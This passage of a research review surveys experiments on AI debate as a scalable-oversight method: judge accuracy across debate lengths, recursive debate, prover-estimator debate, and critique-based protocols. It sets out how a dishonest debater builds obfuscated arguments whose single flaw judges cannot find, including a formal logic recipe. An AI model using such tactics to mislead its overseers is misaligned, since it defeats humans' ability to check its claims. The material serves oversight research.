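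Judges' accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). These percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, of whom 38 were right at first and 53 afterwards. In consultancy sessions with the same number of rounds, accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%, so being asked twice probably doesn't explain the gain. But the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more wrong answers to correct.

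The judges gave no verdict between the turns, so it is unknown how accuracy changed between the first figure and the second. It might have climbed steadily to 57.6%, or it might have reached 65% after the first turn and then dropped to 57.6% as the dishonest debater found better arguments.

Carro and colleagues also gave debates from the same pair of models to weaker AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, although the fall was not quite significant (p = 0.068). If the fall was real, the quality of the debaters can't fully explain it, because GPT-5.2 improved on debates between the same models. A drop in accuracy after several turns may therefore come from the judge, even when the debaters haven't accumulated errors.

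### Why the results don't form a curve

Listed by length, the four studies that used QuALITY stories seem to show that longer debates are better.

| Study | Speeches per side | Who set the length | What the judge saw of the story | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | 1 | Researchers | All of it, for 90 seconds | 68–72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | 2 | Researchers | All of it, for up to 5 minutes per judgment | 72% with the weaker reason to abstain |
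| Michael and colleagues | 2.7 on average | Judge | Quotations only | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | 3 | Researchers | Quotations only | 88% |

But accuracy jumped when the researchers hid the story, and many other things changed at the same time. The debaters went from freelance writers to competitive debaters and then to GPT-4-Turbo. The researchers also selected the questions differently, and judges in the two-turn study could abstain, which lowers the share of right answers. Michael and colleagues say that their absolute accuracy isn't comparable with that of the earlier studies.

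They do list length as one possible reason why their debates helped and the earlier ones didn't. Their argument is as much about the debaters' incentives as about the amount of evidence. In a debate with a known last turn, a debater can lie at the end and nobody can answer. If the judge may always ask for another round, the opponent may get to answer any claim, so a debater has less reason to lie even when the debate turns out to be short. On this view, a one-round debate that could have continued is different from one that had to stop. Cutting finished transcripts at various points would test the first kind, and announcing different lengths in advance would test the second.

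Either test would be expensive with people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in judge accuracy from 84% to 89%, at the usual 5% significance level and with independent debates, researchers would need about 730 debates of each length. Michael and colleagues collected 154 human debates, and their work took nearly a year from the first pilots to the final results. Reusing the same transcripts or judges at several lengths would reduce the number needed, but a judge who has given a verdict after round one may be reluctant to change it after round three. Khan and colleagues used only model judges when they varied the number of rounds from one to six.

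## Debates that descend a tree of sub-claims

The human debates described so far were all linear. A team at OpenAI tried recursive debate with people in the second half of 2019. People who understood physics played the AI debaters, and people who knew little physics judged. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described the rules in *Writeup* in early 2020. At the end of that year, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often win under such rules with an argument whose flaw nobody could find.

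### Physics questions, one branch at a time

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles. One asks whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate.

The early debates were free text, with up to 350 characters per speech. They didn't work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on one. The dishonest debater would ignore a question or steer towards another part of the argument. In one transcript, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice varied in density. The opponent pretended not to understand and asked a new question.

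So the team made the debaters narrow the debate each round. A round starts with a claim by one debater and an objection by the other. Both support their side with two to four smaller claims, using at most 250 characters, and then object to parts of the other's argument. Each debater then concedes or challenges the objections to their own argument. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the debaters drop the others. When they reach a depth limit, or no challenged objection remains, the judge decides the last round, and its winner wins the debate.

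Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a smaller version of the prime-counting debate, which counts the primes up to 20. The dishonest debater claims there are nine, and the honest debater objects that there are eight. To defend nine, the dishonest debater claims that five of them are 10 or less. The honest debater objects that only four are, and the debate moves down to this disagreement. The dishonest debater claims that two of the five lie between 5 and 10, and the honest debater objects that only one does. The judge rules on this last disagreement.

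If "between 5 and 10" includes 5, there are two primes, 5 and 7, but then the argument counts 5 twice and the total of five doesn't follow. A dishonest debater could include 5 to defend the count and exclude it to defend the total. To prevent this, the rules allow cross-examination, in which the honest debater questions a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made the claim. The copy's answers therefore can't depend on which part of the argument is attacked later. In this example, the copy answers that "between 5 and 10" means greater than 5 and at most 10, which leaves only 7, so the claim is false.

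Ambiguity also caused trouble in the physics debates. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there isn't one. Cross-examination forces the debater to choose a meaning. Since a person can't be copied and saved for later questioning, the researchers proposed that human debaters replay the debate whenever an answer surprised the one who asked.

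The researchers made two more changes by the end of 2020. First, they deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing the next branch, and ended the debate when neither debater would accept the deduction. They did this to stop a dishonest debater from returning to the same question so that the debate never reached a point the judge could decide. Second, they screened the judges, because crowd workers had often been inattentive or reasoned poorly. New judges had to get all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong.

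Debaters had to pay to add another level, so a debater who expected to win at the current level had little reason to go deeper. Depth therefore depended on how the debate was going, and comparing deep debates with shallow ones would have been as misleading as comparing linear debates whose judges chose when to stop.

### A false argument with one flaw

An early sign of the problem came when Barnes argued both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes. She believed that without friction the water would squirt equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual-motion machine. But she could also argue that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt further, using Bernoulli's principle that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't identify the faulty step.

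Barnes and Christiano describe how a dishonest debater can build such obfuscated arguments on purpose. The debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if their answer is wrong. The sub-claim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it should support the answer if the judge accepts it. The debater argues that the sub-claim is true and that the answer follows from it, then defends each statement in the same way. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has a collection of useful false claims that nobody has refuted.

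Their formal-logic example shows why this works. A debater defending a false claim F picks a statement A that both debaters consider 50% likely, then claims that A is true and that A ⇒ F ("if A, then F") is true. Together these would prove F, so one of them must be false. If A is true, the false claim is A ⇒ F, because A is true and F is not. Otherwise, the false claim is A itself. The honest debater knows that one of the two is false but has to guess which one to attack.

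If the honest debater attacks A, the opponent picks another 50% statement, B, and claims B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. If the honest debater attacks A ⇒ F, the opponent picks a statement C and claims C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) and (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F). The tree now has two levels and four leaves, and exactly one leaf is false.

| What is actually the case | The only false leaf |
|---|---|
| A is true, C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
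| A is true, C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| A is false, B is true | B ⇒ A |
| A is false, B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |

In the first row, A is true, so both statements that support A are true, because an "if" statement with a true conclusion is always true. C is true and A ⇒ F is false, so C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) is false. The remaining leaf has that false statement as its premise, so it is true. Each row has a probability of one quarter if A, B and C are independent.

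The debater can split any leaf again in the same way. A true statement always splits into two true ones, and a false statement into one true and one false. So a tree with d levels has 2^d leaves, and if the root statement is false, exactly one leaf is false.

An honest debater who guesses at every level reaches the false leaf with probability 1/2^d. Even if the judge never misjudges a leaf, the honest debater wins only 25% of debates with two levels, 3% with five and 0.1% with ten. The geometric error formula gives the same figures for an error rate of 50% per level, although the honest debater here makes no careless mistakes. A debater who knew whether A, B and C were true would win at any depth.

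A larger number of flaws makes a debate only a little more likely to find one. Barnes and colleagues point out that each random choice of branch rules out about half of the remaining flaws. With eight flaws in a balanced tree, about one is left after three levels, and a much deeper debate will probably miss them all.

Repeating the debate would help if the argument were small. With ten levels and one flaw, random choices would find the flaw in about one debate in a thousand. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate might verify arguments too long for a person to understand, but that these arguments may still have to be small relative to the computation used in training. The exception is an argument so robust that it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

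### Honest arguments that look the same

Judges can't easily learn to reject obfuscated arguments, because these can look like honest ones. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number used as a challenge in cryptography. The honest debater argues that it has prime factors because a test shows that it isn't prime, and gives a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater argues that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater can't say which of these two claims is false without factoring the number. The dishonest debater can likewise reply that the honest debater's proof must contain a mistake, without saying where.

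The researchers don't think this example would fool anyone, since factoring is obviously much harder than checking the proof. They saw no such obvious difference in the physics debates, where honest arguments were also long and a mistake in any of their many steps could undermine them. An expert may know the answer from experience with similar problems, but a judge without that experience needs a much longer explanation.

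The researchers published two partial trees for honest arguments. Each already had around 30 nodes with less than half of the tree expanded. The largest disagreement about a leaf was between about 100% and 96%, and a judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable to demand.

Small differences in the probability of each step matter because they compound. A conclusion that needs 30 independent steps is 74% likely if each step is 99% likely, but only 29% likely if each is 96% likely. A dishonest debater could therefore cast doubt on a true conclusion by being slightly too sceptical about every step, without saying anything obviously false.

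One of the honest trees, for a problem about three icebergs, also contained the kind of mistake that the geometric formula describes. The tree had more than 20 nodes, with only one branch followed to a leaf. Its author noted that the honest debater would probably lose if the judge ruled on node 9, because they hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations would be available. The debater would have had to rebuild that part of the argument to cover all the forces on the iceberg, including buoyancy in air.

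Neither Barnes and Christiano nor the earlier write-up published figures for judge accuracy by depth. Their evidence is a set of example trees and their own experience of trying to find the flaws. When a reader asked whether they had tested if other experts could find the flaws in the transcripts, Barnes replied, "Not systematically". In a 2021 podcast interview, she told Daniel Filan that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for this work, and described it as fiddling around with people who played the models' part. The examples show that a skilled person can build an obfuscated argument that another skilled person fails to refute, but not how often this happens or whether it happens more often in deeper debates.

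### Asking the opponent for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* changes who has to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into sub-claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each one a probability. The prover then chooses a sub-claim whose probability is too high or too low, says which, and the debate moves down to that sub-claim. In the logic example, the estimator could give each of the four leaves 75%, which isn't enough to support F. The prover can't show that any of these probabilities is unreasonable, because it doesn't know which leaf is false either.

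Under the paper's assumptions, an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover with comparable computation, a property called soundness. Completeness means that an honest prover can win too, but here it holds only if small changes in the probabilities of sub-claims don't overturn the conclusion, a condition called stability. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects this. The honest physics trees appear to fail the condition, since a drop from 100% to 96% on many leaves would overturn the conclusion. If they do, the estimator would beat true arguments as well as false ones.

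In 2025, Barnes, Irving and his collaborator Jacob Pfau discussed online how much the new protocol had settled. Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Pfau suggested it should, at least for people who had thought obfuscation also threatened soundness. Barnes replied that she had always seen it as a problem of completeness, because a judge can be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but it is hard to also accept the honest ones. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples in her 2020 report.

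She was also less sure about her own experiments. She found it plausible that, under fairly weak assumptions about what the debaters know, her recipe fails for some false claims. Her honest debaters may also have used poor tactics, and might have done better with arguments based on several independent lines of evidence. If so, the need for 99% confidence at every leaf of the tree would partly reflect how people built their arguments in 2019 and 2020.

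Irving agreed that the question needed more experiments with people, along with datasets designed to bring out obfuscated arguments. He thought the experiments since the 2018 paper had been too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem. Barnes wanted to test whether well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate get the right answer with very high reliability. A study that aims to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin needs many debates, which limits the resources and depth of each one. Pfau proposed questions about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where only the debaters see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different but correct proof, and the honest debater would have to argue about what makes a proof natural.

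Barnes's high standard would also make some experiments smaller. If judges got 29 independent debates right in a row, researchers could rule out an accuracy of 90% or lower at the usual 5% significance level. Repeating this at two, four and six levels would take 87 debates, far fewer than are needed to detect a five-point difference between two lengths. But this only works if judges are almost always right at each depth.

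*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), an AAAI symposium paper, reports the first attempt to train debaters on the prover-estimator protocol, using language models and QuALITY questions. The prover and the estimator each started as a copy of a Llama model with one billion parameters. Training ran for up to 100 rounds, each with three debates on every question in a batch. A stronger model, such as GPT-5 mini, checked the claims several times and took the majority verdict. The estimator was trained to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth (0 or 1). The prover was trained by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

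Neither the estimator nor the prover clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and its Brier score kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the larger one took four days to train for 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the first sub-claim didn't represent the original claim, and the second had little to do with the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it could read the whole passage.

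Guan and Hou match these failures to the theory's assumptions:

| What the theory assumes | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| The estimator gives calibrated probabilities | Its Brier score was noisy and didn't consistently improve |
| Decompositions are stable | Sub-claims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support |
| Each player responds well to the other | The prover hardly changed, and its reward was negative or near zero |
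| The final check is reliable | Rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

Guan and Hou argue that the failure isn't merely a matter of scale, and that a protocol can have the right incentives while gradient-based training fails to find the behaviour those incentives favour. The results support a narrower conclusion, because the prover hardly changed and the experiment therefore can't show how a prover that responded to the incentives would behave. Guan and Hou also list the small models, the limited computing power and the lack of direct training on good decompositions as likely causes.

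The study provides no evidence on the effect of depth either, because Guan and Hou didn't compare depths. They limited how deep the trees could go to save computation. They report no accuracy on held-out questions and didn't test obfuscated arguments. The incoherent sub-claims suggest another way recursion could fail. If a sub-claim is unrelated to its parent, a correct ruling on it provides no evidence about the original question, and each further level adds another chance for this to happen.

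### Accuracy measured at each level

The research organisation Ought directly compared accuracy at different depths in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then built an argument for the claim, and another expert added quotations to rebut it. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw supporting and rebutting quotations. At depth 2, the claim rested on several sub-claims, each with its own quotations.

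Judges evaluated every step of the tree and nobody chose a branch, so this isn't a recursive debate. Each judge was supposed to see only one step. At least four people judged each step, and the researchers counted a claim as true only if every step passed. An argument with more steps therefore gave judges more chances to catch a false claim, but also to reject a true one.

| Depth | Average steps per tree | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
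|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 4.2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Accuracy rose with depth, but the gain from depth 1 to depth 2 was small. Judges assessed 33 of 51 claims correctly (65%) at depth 1 and 34 of 49 (69%) at depth 2. Ought says its results don't show whether the two depths differ significantly.

Even this small gain could come from the study's design. The researchers chose the pass mark for a step after seeing the data, separately for each depth. With three other settings, accuracy at depth 2 was 67%, 59% and 55%. Some judges at depth 2 could read more text than those at depth 1. The experts were also told to choose claims that trees of depth 2 would support best, which should favour that depth.

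The wrong verdicts are more informative about the effect of an extra level. With one fixed pass mark, 12 of the 24 true claims failed at depth 2. In 8 of those 12, mistakes by the experts who built the argument contributed substantially, such as choosing an ambiguous claim or leaving out clear evidence. Some of these mistakes were in the original claim and would have mattered at any depth, so the 8 cases don't give an error rate per level.

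In 6 of the 12 cases, the tree was probably too small. A reviewer may spend two paragraphs showing that a film is innovative without ever calling it that, and a few short quotations can't convey this. Ought suggested using deeper trees. These could help with indirect evidence but also give the experts more opportunities to make mistakes, and the experiment was too small to show which effect is larger.

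Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) went one level further in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. Two people answer a question independently, and another person reads both answers, writes a critique and gives their own answer. Someone else can then critique two such critiques, and a third-order critique compares two of those second-order critiques. In the human experiments, 32 university graduates took these roles on sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. In other experiments, an AI model produced the answers and critiques, and a person did only the last step.

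| Questions | Who produced the earlier steps | Person answers alone | Critique | Critique of critiques | Third order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English exam | People | 49% | 58% | 61% | 67% |
| School mathematics | People | 66% | 83% | 91% | 94% |
| Harder mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Harder mathematics | Qwen2.5-72B | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| Exam for English majors | Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% |
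| Exam for English majors | Qwen2.5-72B | 34% | 67% | 64% | 72% |

When people did every step, accuracy rose at each level, and in three other sets of questions it rose up to the critique of critiques. Much of this gain comes from the extra work. A third-order critique takes about as much effort as seven answers, and a majority vote among seven answers reached 57% on the English exam and 86% in mathematics. Third-order critiques still beat the vote by 10 and 8 points, respectively.

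The last level alone added much less. Using the same total effort for a vote among critiques of critiques gave 63% in English and 91% in mathematics, 4 and 3 points below the third-order figures. On 64 questions, the gaps are about three questions in English and two in mathematics, too few to rule out chance.

When a model produced the earlier steps, the third-order critique was less accurate than the critique of critiques in three of four cases. If each set had 64 questions, the drops were small, between one and three questions, and the one rise was about five. In these experiments, accuracy seems to level off after one or two critiques, and no result shows a steady decline.

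The design differs from debate in two ways that probably make errors less harmful. First, nobody has to defend a wrong answer, so nobody has a reason to build an obfuscated argument, and a critic can reject both of the answers below. Second, each critic sees all the earlier steps, so a mistake at one level can be corrected at the next, as in a linear debate.

Wen and colleagues also had models do every step. Over all questions, critiques of any order rarely did better than the model's first answers. The researchers then looked at harder questions, which the model had answered correctly at least once but less than 70% of the time. On those from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 26% to 40% with one critique, then was 38% and 39% with further levels of critique. Part of the first jump may be an artefact, because choosing questions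 on which a model happened to do badly makes its next attempt look better.

In the same study, when Qwen2.5-14B received one right answer and one wrong one, it chose correctly 55.5% of the time as a first-order critic, 55.7% as a second-order critic and 52.3% as a third-order critic. When both answers were right, it kept the right answer at least 97% of the time, and when both were wrong, it found the right one less than 2% of the time. Adding levels therefore helped this model little, because a critic nearly always repeated the answer when the two it received agreed and did only slightly better than chance when they disagreed.

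## Language-model debates with a fixed judge and more rounds

Language models make it easy to vary the length of a debate while keeping the questions, debaters and judge the same, which the human studies could not do. Three research teams have done this, or something close to it, with models not trained to debate or judge. Accuracy rarely improved after the first exchange. A fourth study asked the debaters after each speech how likely they were to win, and their answers may help explain why later rounds add so little.

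### One to six rounds on hidden stories

Khan and colleagues ran the longest series, in which two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated 400 QuALITY questions for up to six rounds. Model judges that could not see the story read the transcripts. The debater drafted sixteen versions of each speech, and a preference model, also GPT-4-Turbo, picked the one it rated most persuasive (best-of-N sampling with N = 16).

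Judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy then stayed about the same through six rounds, while the accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, fell significantly after the second round. Both models are now several generations old, so the contrast between them is more informative than how accurate either one was.

The contrast limits what error compounding can explain. Both judges assessed the same debaters on the same questions, so the honest debater had the same number of chances to make a mistake in front of each. If every mistake lost the debate, as in the geometric formula, accuracy should have fallen with both judges. Khan and colleagues attribute the decline to weaker judges being unable to deliberate effectively as the rounds continue. The two explanations could also combine, with the honest debater making more mistakes in longer debates but only a weak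 judge being misled by them.

Small gains or losses in accuracy between debate lengths are hard to interpret. With 400 questions and an accuracy near 75%, the standard error is about two percentage points, so a change of three or four points between two lengths could be noise.

The researchers also suggest that extra rounds didn't help even the stronger judge because the wrong debater becomes more persuasive as the debate goes on. They attribute this partly to the honest debater's poor choice of quotations, the most common fault in the debates that human judges got wrong. Another of their experiments fits this explanation, because GPT-4-Turbo judges were more accurate when debaters could only quote from the story than when they could both quote and argue, and least accurate when debaters could only argue. An honest debater who has used up the good quotations, or who repeats old ones, would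 fill the later rounds with argument, which the wrong side can produce just as easily.

However, a later figure in the same paper suggests that lying gets harder as the debate gets longer. When GPT-4-Turbo rated the drafts of each speech, the probability it gave the dishonest debater fell from round to round, and the probability it gave the honest debater rose.

Both results can be true because the ratings came from GPT-4-Turbo, whereas the clear fall in accuracy came from GPT-3.5-Turbo. A speech whose flaws a strong model detects may still convince a weaker one.

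Even for a single judge, the average probability given to the wrong answer can change while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a judge gives the wrong answer a probability of 40% in three quarters of debates and 60% in the rest. After more rounds, these become 20% and 70%. The average falls from 45% to 32.5% and the judge is more confident in every debate, but it still picks the right answer in the same three quarters of them.

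The ratings also measure something narrower than a verdict. Kenton and colleagues, who adapted the method for their 2024 study, explain that the original version scored each draft against a dummy argument, so the rating doesn't depend on what the opponent said in that round. The judge reads both sides, but sees only the best of the sixteen drafts. The gap between the best and worst drafts was much wider for the wrong debater, so the typical wrong speech could get weaker over the rounds while the chosen one stayed convincing.

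Nor does a flat curve require the wrong debater to have gained anything, since the first round may already have settled the question.

In consultancy, by contrast, judges became more accurate with more rounds. Both the honest and the dishonest consultant became less persuasive each round. Khan and colleagues think this happened because asking more questions made the judge less inclined to go along with the consultant. Accuracy can rise this way only if the dishonest consultant loses more persuasiveness than the honest one. For example, if the honest consultant's win rate drops from 90% to 85% and the dishonest one's from 80% to 60%, judge accuracy rises from 55% to 62.5%.

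An extra round of consultancy includes a question from the judge, and an extra round of standard debate doesn't, so the two curves don't show the effect of the same change. But adding questions to debate doesn't seem to help. When GPT-4-Turbo questioned the debaters after each round, every model judge that read the resulting three-round debates was less accurate than with debates without questions.

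Khan and colleagues did improve the verdicts by having GPT-4-Turbo judge the same transcript three times and taking the majority vote. This raised accuracy by about four percentage points, removing 19% of the errors, and more votes didn't help further. So some of the judge's mistakes were random, and rereading a short debate corrected more of them than adding speeches did.

### One round or three on nine tasks

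QuALITY may be an unusual test, because the judge depends on quotations and one good quotation can settle a question. Kenton and colleagues therefore compared one round with three on nine tasks of 128 questions each. Three tasks hid an article from the judge. Five others covered mathematics, logic, general knowledge and graduate-level science with nothing hidden, and one used questions with images. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters. Four models, from Gemma 7B up to Gemini Pro 1.5, served as judges, although only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge the image questions.

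The number of rounds had no significant effect on judge accuracy for any type of task, in debate or in consultancy. In a one-round debate, both sides write at the same time without seeing the other's argument, so comparing one round with several also tests whether rebuttal helps. The results showed no sign that it does.

In round two, the researchers told each debater to list the biggest flaws in the opponent's argument and attack them. In round three, they told each debater to list the opponent's criticisms and answer them. If rebuttals were useless here, a lack of prompting doesn't explain it.

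This null result does not rule out a small effect of debate length. The 95% interval around an accuracy of 75% is roughly ±7.5 points on a single task with 128 questions, ±4 points for the three hidden-article tasks together, and ±3 points for the five tasks with nothing hidden. The comparison is somewhat more precise than these figures suggest, because both lengths used the same questions. But the study could easily have missed a rise of three points between one and three rounds, as in the earlier model where evidence accumulates and the honest debater makes a mistake 5% of the time. Because it tested only two lengths, it would also have missed a peak at two rounds.

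Debate helped the judges little in the tasks without hidden text. GPT-3.5 did slightly better with a debate than when it answered alone (p = 0.037). Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference, and Gemini Pro 1.5, which was as strong as the debaters, did worse. If three rounds of debate barely improve accuracy over no debate, there is little room for accuracy to rise between the first round and the third.

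The judges' mistakes suggest one reason. The researchers read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly, 12 from a logic task called PrOntoQA and 12 from TruthfulQA. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use this refutation, and another round is unlikely to fix that.

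This is nearly the opposite of what happened with human judges and hidden stories, where the honest debater was usually at fault. The causes were more mixed in the TruthfulQA debates. Six of the 12 questions were ambiguous, which the dishonest debater exploited, and only two of the errors came from obviously weak debating by the honest side.

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the order of speeches affects judge accuracy. In the standard format, both debaters write simultaneously, while in the sequential format one debater sees the other's latest speech before replying and has the last word. They found no significant difference in accuracy between the formats and concluded that the advantage of speaking last is probably unimportant.

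But average accuracy is a poor way to detect an advantage for the last speaker. Each speaker had the correct answer about equally often, so the advantage would help the honest debater in about half of the debates and the dishonest one in the rest. If judges were right 80% of the time when the honest debater spoke last and 70% when the dishonest one did, overall accuracy would be 75%, which a format with no advantage for either side could also produce. Comparing how often each speaker wins would test for it directly.

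The researchers call the flat accuracy across rounds "a mildly negative sign" for debate as a training method, but note that the debaters had not been trained to win. Training might teach models to use later rounds to attack what the opponent said earlier. The judges may also have lacked practice, because developers usually tune models to answer questions directly and rarely to weigh opposing speeches.

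### One critique or a full exchange

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, repeats the test with much newer models and a different format. A proposer writes a solution, and a critic agrees or disagrees with it and gives reasons. Two rounds of speeches follow, and then the judge decides whether the solution is correct. In the short version, the judge sees only the solution and the critic's opening.

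The judges can see everything the debaters see. The tasks are 976 competitive-programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Software checks the programming solutions against hidden tests. In each puzzle, the solver infers a rule from example grids and must produce the exact output grid.

The researchers score the judges by macro-F1, which is the average of two F1 scores, one for "correct" verdicts and one for "incorrect" verdicts. Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are right and the share of solutions deserving that verdict that receive it. In the earlier example of two judges who are both 80% accurate, the one who approves everything has a macro-F1 of 0.44, and the one who catches most of the wrong answers has 0.73.

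The study used five debater-judge pairs. The first two columns of figures below show how often each model solves the problems alone. The next column shows how much macro-F1 rises when the judge sees one critique as well as the solution. The last column compares the full debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defends the solution with no critic present.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater alone | Judge alone | Gain from one critique | Gain from full debate |
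|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +0.185 | +0.140 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +0.177 | +0.140 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +0.140 | +0.157 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | −0.016 | +0.014 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | +0.023 | −0.002 |

Debate helped in the first three pairs, mostly by making judges reject wrong solutions. It made no detectable difference in the last two, where the study could have missed an effect of up to three to five points. In the three pairs where debate helped, the full version was statistically indistinguishable from the short one. The judge gave the same verdict in both versions on 94% to 99% of problems.

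This agreement rate is more informative than a flat accuracy curve. Accuracy can stay level even as errors compound, if later rounds correct as many verdicts as they make wrong. Here the extra speeches changed at most 6% of verdicts in either direction. If 85% of verdicts were right after the opening, and the honest side then had a 5% chance in each of the two rounds of making a mistake that lost the debate, the speeches would have overturned about 8% of all verdicts. Such mistakes must be rarer than that, at least for these three pairs.

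Some of the changes that did occur came from the judge. The researchers looked at code debates in which both the proposer and the critic said the solution was correct, and the judge agreed after the opening but rejected it after the full debate. The judge, Qwen3.5-35B, had tended to invent its own counterexample, often with an arithmetic mistake in the middle, and to trust it over both debaters. Its instructions demanded independent verification and suspicion of the proposer's defence. When the researchers removed these clauses, the tiny deficit of the full debate disappeared:

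| What the judge sees | Original judge | Same judge, simpler instructions | Stronger judge, original instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 0.661 | 0.746 | 0.801 |
| Solution and proposer's defence | 0.692 | 0.774 | 0.805 |
| Solution and one critique | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.837 |

The figures are macro-F1 scores for the first pair in the previous table, and the stronger judge is Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters. Without a critic, a better judge or better instructions raised the scores substantially. Once a critique was present, the score was about 0.85 in every case, regardless of the judge or what came after the critique.

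### When a critique helps

The researchers propose that debate helps only when two conditions hold. The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. The judge must also check the critic's objection instead of reporting it as testimony.

For the first condition, a stronger debater isn't enough. Qwen3.5-35B solved 13 points more of the programming problems than its judge, Qwen3-4B, and debate didn't help. Qwen3.5-122B was only 8.5 points ahead of its judge, and debate helped a great deal. Debaters were better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairs, so that doesn't explain why debate helped only some pairs either. Whether debate helped did correspond to the critic's macro-F1 minus the judge's unaided macro-F1, which was slightly negative for the gpt-oss pair and 0.007 for the smaller Qwen pair.

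For the second condition, the researchers examined samples of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through its own check. In the three pairs that benefited, judges did this 78% to 100% of the time, with or without a critic. The judge gpt-oss-20B did it 67% of the time when it saw only the solution, but 16% when it also saw a critique. For Qwen3-4B, the rate fell from 61% to 25%. These two judges seem to have often skipped their own check once another model had given an opinion. They checked more often after a full debate (31% and 53% of the time, respectively), but their verdicts were no better.

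The conditions explain why one critique would be enough. In the pairs that benefited, the judge's final score was within 0.03 of the critic's, so the judge had in effect adopted the critic's classification. Later speeches could improve on that classification only if the critic learned something, but the rules fixed the critic's position before the speeches began.

When critics were wrong, they had mostly approved a wrong solution and had seldom invented an objection to a correct one. If the critic approves a wrong solution, it agrees with the proposer, and further rounds give the judge no dispute to settle. More rounds can therefore only help with questions on which the debaters already disagree.

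Five pairs are a small sample for a general rule, as the researchers acknowledge. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so we can't tell from the data whether either condition would be enough on its own. Debate helped both pairs that worked on the puzzles but only one of the three that worked on code, so task difficulty may also matter. The study doesn't test whether rebuttals are useful when models train on the verdicts.

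### Debaters who become more confident

Later rounds would be worth having if debaters learned from the exchange, because they could then concede a point or the whole debate. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, give some reason to doubt that untrained models do this. They had ten models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, debate six policy motions over three rounds: an opening, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, the debater privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning.

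Debaters' average confidence rose during the debates in every version of the experiment, each of which had 60 debates. Well-calibrated debaters should, on average, neither gain nor lose confidence, because a good round for one side is a bad round for the other.

| Version | After opening | After rebuttal | After final speech | Both sides above 75% at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% of debates |
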